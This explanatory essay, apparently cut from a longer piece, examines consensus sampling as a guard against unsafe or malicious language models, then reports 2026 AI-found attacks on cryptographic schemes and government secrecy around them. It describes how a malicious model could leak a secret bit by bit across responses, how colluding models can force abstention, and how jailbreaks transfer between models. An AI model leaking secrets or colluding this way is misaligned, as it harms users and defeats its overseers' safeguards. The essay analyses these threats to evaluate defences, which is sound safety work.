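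Nikhil Vyas and colleagues, whose 2023 method for copyright protection inspired this one, found little overlap in their experiments even between models trained in the same way. Overlap might not always be so low, because a model's choices aren't independent. For example, a model that starts with one style of punctuation tends to stick to it. Overlap is also much easier to get for yes-or-no answers or chemical formulas than for essays. Kalai and colleagues suggest letting a small, trusted model write the final answer with short hints from larger ones. However, models from different companies, which are less likely to share the same flaw, are probably also less likely to produce the same text.

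How much a multiplier of 135 matters depends on how likely a safe model is to produce the output in question. A safe model would produce a particular hidden card number by accident less than once in 10²⁰ attempts, and 135 times that is still negligible. The guarantee is weaker for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Adam Kalai guessed that today's models have maybe a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and a guarantee of ten times 5% offers little protection. If the same jailbreak works on every model, no model is safe for that prompt and the guarantee offers no protection. This is a realistic worry because, as Gluch notes, adversarial inputs often transfer from one language model to another.

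Small leaks can also add up over many responses. A malicious model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, or about 2.6 bits when R is 5. The hidden card number takes 67 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out leaking all of it over 26 responses. Some harms, such as bias that appears only across many answers, don't correspond to any set of unsafe outputs.

Above all, the method needs several safe models to begin with. Adam Kalai said of finding them, "I don't have an answer".

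### Doing without abstention

In December 2025, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology and a Tsinghua University institute proposed a version of consensus sampling that always answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical, and that malicious models can make it abstain more by giving low probabilities to good answers. In the paper's simulations with colluding models, consensus sampling abstained 83% of the time.

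The new version keeps a list of the candidates that the rule rejected. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists the s candidates that came closest to acceptance. It then adds up the n − s largest probabilities for each, where n is the number of models, and returns the candidate with the highest total.

In the example above, n − s is 1, so the last step picks whichever shortlisted candidate has the highest probability under any single model. If u is on the shortlist, it is picked, because model 3 gives it a probability of 0.9. This raises the overall risk from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or to 2.7% if the shortlist leaves out repeats. The new version's proof includes a term for this extra risk but treats it as negligible, which is reasonable only if the fallback is very rare. That requires a lot of overlap or very many rounds.

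Averaged over three settings, the new version raises the reported "safe rate" from 13% under consensus sampling to 77%, and cuts abstention from 76% to zero. The safe rate is how often the final answer came from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. By subtraction, consensus sampling returned an answer from an unsafe model about 12% of the time, and the new version about 23%. A larger share of the new version's answers come from safe models, but somebody who would rather have no answer than a malicious one is worse off with it. The measure also doesn't show how many answers were harmful, since a malicious model can produce a harmless output that the others would have produced too.

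When the overlap is large, a simpler way to avoid abstaining is to keep sampling until the rule accepts something. In the example, this raises the risk only from 0.21% to 0.22%. When the overlap is small, it could take a very long time, and the limit on risk becomes too high to be useful. Kalai and colleagues proved that any method that abstains less often than theirs on the same models must allow a larger multiple of the safe models' risk in the worst case.

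## AI-assisted attacks on the assumptions behind cryptography

Many cryptographic guarantees hold only while some mathematical problem stays hard, and AI models have become very good at mathematics. In 2024, the threat that concerned Kalai was the quantum computer. "All our cryptographic schemes are based on hard problems," she told a press conference in Heidelberg. Skuse heard her say there that quantum computers are a risk for humanity, because people rely on secure communication every time they shop online. A year later she told Woods that "most of cryptography goes away" if an adversary has a quantum computer.

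Kalai had been able to imagine where big data and quantum computing would take her field, but not where AI would, and she wondered what her three children should study. Woods added that AI models might solve problems that Kalai can't, which raises the question of whether they might solve the ones her certificates depend on. This possibility was mostly speculation in 2025, but in 2026 AI models began to find mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic schemes.

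### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. NIST was considering HAWK as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

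The attack lowers the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. If each step took a billionth of a second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old level of security, and short keys were much of its appeal. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

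Nobody had deployed HAWK, and NIST runs these competitions so that people can find such flaws early. Human researchers had already broken another candidate, SIKE, with an hour of computation on a laptop. The HAWK attack is new in that a non-specialist was able to find it for $100,000.

Mythos also sped up the best attack of its type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it is not a practical threat. Mythos came up with it in a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because running it shows whether it recovers the key. In Kalai's terms, a recovered key is a short certificate, whereas the verifier has to read a long argument when an attack is impractical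 to run.

### Learning with errors

The next result came closer to Kalai's own work. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations when the right-hand sides are slightly wrong. Here is a small example with two unknowns, modulo 97, in which each right-hand side may be off by 1:

12x + 35y ≈ 50

41x + 7y ≈ 66

The secret is x = 5 and y = 8, which gives exact values of 49 and 67. If you treat 50 and 66 as exact and solve the equations in the usual way, you get x = 11 and y = 42, because the usual method multiplies the equations, including their errors, by large numbers. With two unknowns, you could collect a few more equations and try all 9,409 possible pairs, but nobody knows a feasible method for many hundreds of unknowns, even with a quantum computer.

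A SNARG that Kalai presented at the Simons Institute in 2023 relies on LWE being hard to solve. If someone found a fast way to solve LWE, there would no longer be a proof that forging the SNARG's certificates is infeasible, though the method wouldn't automatically produce forgeries.

Plain LWE needs a large table of random coefficients, which makes keys big. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are structured versions that generate most of the table from a few rows. For instance, the row (a, b, c, d) might determine the next row, (−d, a, b, c), and so on. A 256-by-256 block then takes 256 numbers to describe instead of 65,536, but the pattern may also help an attacker.

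Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on Module-LWE. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Chrome, Safari and most web servers already support ML-KEM. Signal and iMessage also use it.

### The November algorithm

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that its unreleased Claude models had found for some of these structured problems (Inquisitr, *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption*, 2026). Outside cryptographers had seen the work two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says the algorithm applies to some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time.

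Let n be the size of each structured block. As an idealised comparison, suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes n^(log₂ n). As n goes from 256 to 512 to 1,024, the old attack goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² to 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while the new one goes only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁰⁰. Making the blocks bigger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

CIRG, which used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the computation it requires, found that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer, and even those are infeasible. For ML-KEM's blocks of size 256, the simplified formula gives only 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large organisation could carry out, but it leaves out a multiplier in the exponent. A multiplier of 16 is enough to turn 2⁶⁴ into 2¹⁰²⁴. The standards also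 become stronger by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so the comparison above doesn't describe them directly.

Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice problems such as plain LWE, and no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with ordinary computers. CIRG says that other results in the same November release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. If anything, the release was good news for Kalai's 2023 SNARG.

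The structured schemes deserve more caution. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but it isn't clear whether these will make the standards easier to break. It also mentions other attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, preferably at their highest security levels and in combination with schemes based on different mathematics.

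### What the companies and the government withheld

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They didn't name the schemes, describe the methods or say how much computing an attack would take. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that, on the same day, eight technology companies backed a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

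The warning was about the private discoveries, which, as Goldwasser points out, are separate from the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged and suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic reported. As Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, that statement seems to cover only the published work.

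Much of the speculation that Soghoian collected concerns elliptic curves, the basis of another widely used kind of public-key cryptography. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list of methods to remove that the hidden discovery may be an attack on 256-bit curves using ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers often call a scheme broken if any attack beats its intended security level, even an attack that nobody could run in practice. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories, and none of these accounts confirms which schemes are affected.

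The delay matters more for encryption than for Kalai's certificates. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them when a method becomes available, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. If you checked a certificate in 2024 and nobody could forge one then, a break in 2026 doesn't make the result false. You would just have to stop accepting new certificates of that type, along with old ones whose date you can't establish.

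### What each guarantee depends on

Kalai's 2024 remark about hard problems was a little too broad, and her own protocol with Goldwasser and Rothblum (GKR) is an exception. Even a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of mathematics can't push its chance of cheating successfully above a set limit in an interactive proof like GKR, because that limit comes from counting the points where two polynomials agree.

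Other guarantees need at least a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Pimpale explains that one-way functions are enough for digital signatures, while public-key encryption needs problems with more structure.

| Guarantee | Hardness assumption | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof (GKR) | None | Random questions that the prover can't predict |
| SNARG that Kalai presented in 2023 | LWE | Public parameters that nobody has rigged |
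| Digital signature | One-way functions, in principle | A signing key that stays secret |
| Cryptographic watermark | Numbers that nobody can tell from random without the key | A secret key, and text that nobody has edited too much |
| Consensus sampling | None | Enough safe models that overlap, with accurate probabilities |
| Public-key encryption | A structured problem, such as factoring or LWE | A decryption key that stays secret |

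The first row changes if the proof must also keep something secret. In Heidelberg, Kalai explained that turning any proof into a zero-knowledge proof requires one-way functions, unless there are two provers who can't talk to each other. Removing the interaction usually involves a hash function. Someone who wants to check a superhuman mathematician's computation without assuming that certain problems are too hard for it could keep the interaction, but would then have to question the prover directly each time.

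### How worried to be

In September, Pimpale warned that AI might end public-key encryption altogether. One-way functions are so varied that it would be very surprising if all of them failed, but public-key encryption depends on a handful of highly structured problems that AI may be well suited to attacking. Developers can easily check whether an attack has recovered a key, so they can reward a model for success and train it on gradually harder ciphers. Pimpale also points to McEliece, an encryption scheme that had lasted nearly fifty years. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on it that, by preliminary estimates, requires less computation than NIST's security thresholds.

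If public-key encryption failed, signatures and hash functions could survive, as could encryption between people who already share a key. But two strangers could no longer agree on a secret over the internet. They would have to meet or trust an intermediary, which a government could order to decrypt their messages. Pimpale suggests splitting the intermediary's role among, say, five providers in different countries, so that producing a key would require any three of them to cooperate.

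The 2026 results support only part of this argument. The attacks on HAWK and on structured lattices exploit mathematical structure. But plain LWE is also enough for public-key encryption, with larger keys, and it looked stronger after November. Pimpale concedes that breaking one scheme is much easier than showing that every scheme is breakable. The more pressing worry is that schemes could be broken faster than they can be replaced. Pimpale cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to come into use, so a break every few years could do much of the same damage as breaking every scheme.

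In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) sees no immediate threat. He wants systems that can switch algorithms easily and more use of hash-based cryptography, because he considers hash functions less patterned and so more resistant to AI. He has an interest in this advice, since he runs StarkWare and helped invent the hash-based proofs called STARKs, but CIRG also recommends diversity. Hash functions can't replace ML-KEM, though, because nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from them alone. They aren't immune to AI either, as Anthropic reported gains of less than tenfold in attacks on two hash functions, including Poseidon, which was designed for proof systems. Still, hash functions are the main ingredient in Kilian's and Micali's short proofs, so some short certificates could outlast public-key encryption.

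Goldwasser welcomes the attacks as stress tests that strengthen cryptography, for instance by showing how large keys should be. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Such software generally relies on structured lattices, so she has a stake in how people react to the November result. Her argument is persuasive for HAWK, whose designers could withdraw it before anyone depended on it, but less comforting for a scheme already built into billions of devices.

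AI could also help the defenders. Anthropic expects designers to review their schemes with AI and hopes that models will eventually help design stronger ones. A model can write a reduction in a formal language so that a computer can check every step, which would avoid the month of human checking that the AES result needed. But that check can't show that the underlying problem is hard.

Failed attempts by AI models to break a scheme are useful evidence that it is secure, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. US policy may instead be moving towards restricting this research. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the agency has already asked labs to stop. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that possible rules include security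 clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses.

Goldwasser accepts caution about disclosing dangerous results but opposes slowing the research itself, since adversaries can make the same discoveries. If companies and agencies keep successful attacks secret, the lack of a published attack no longer gives outsiders much evidence that a problem is hard.
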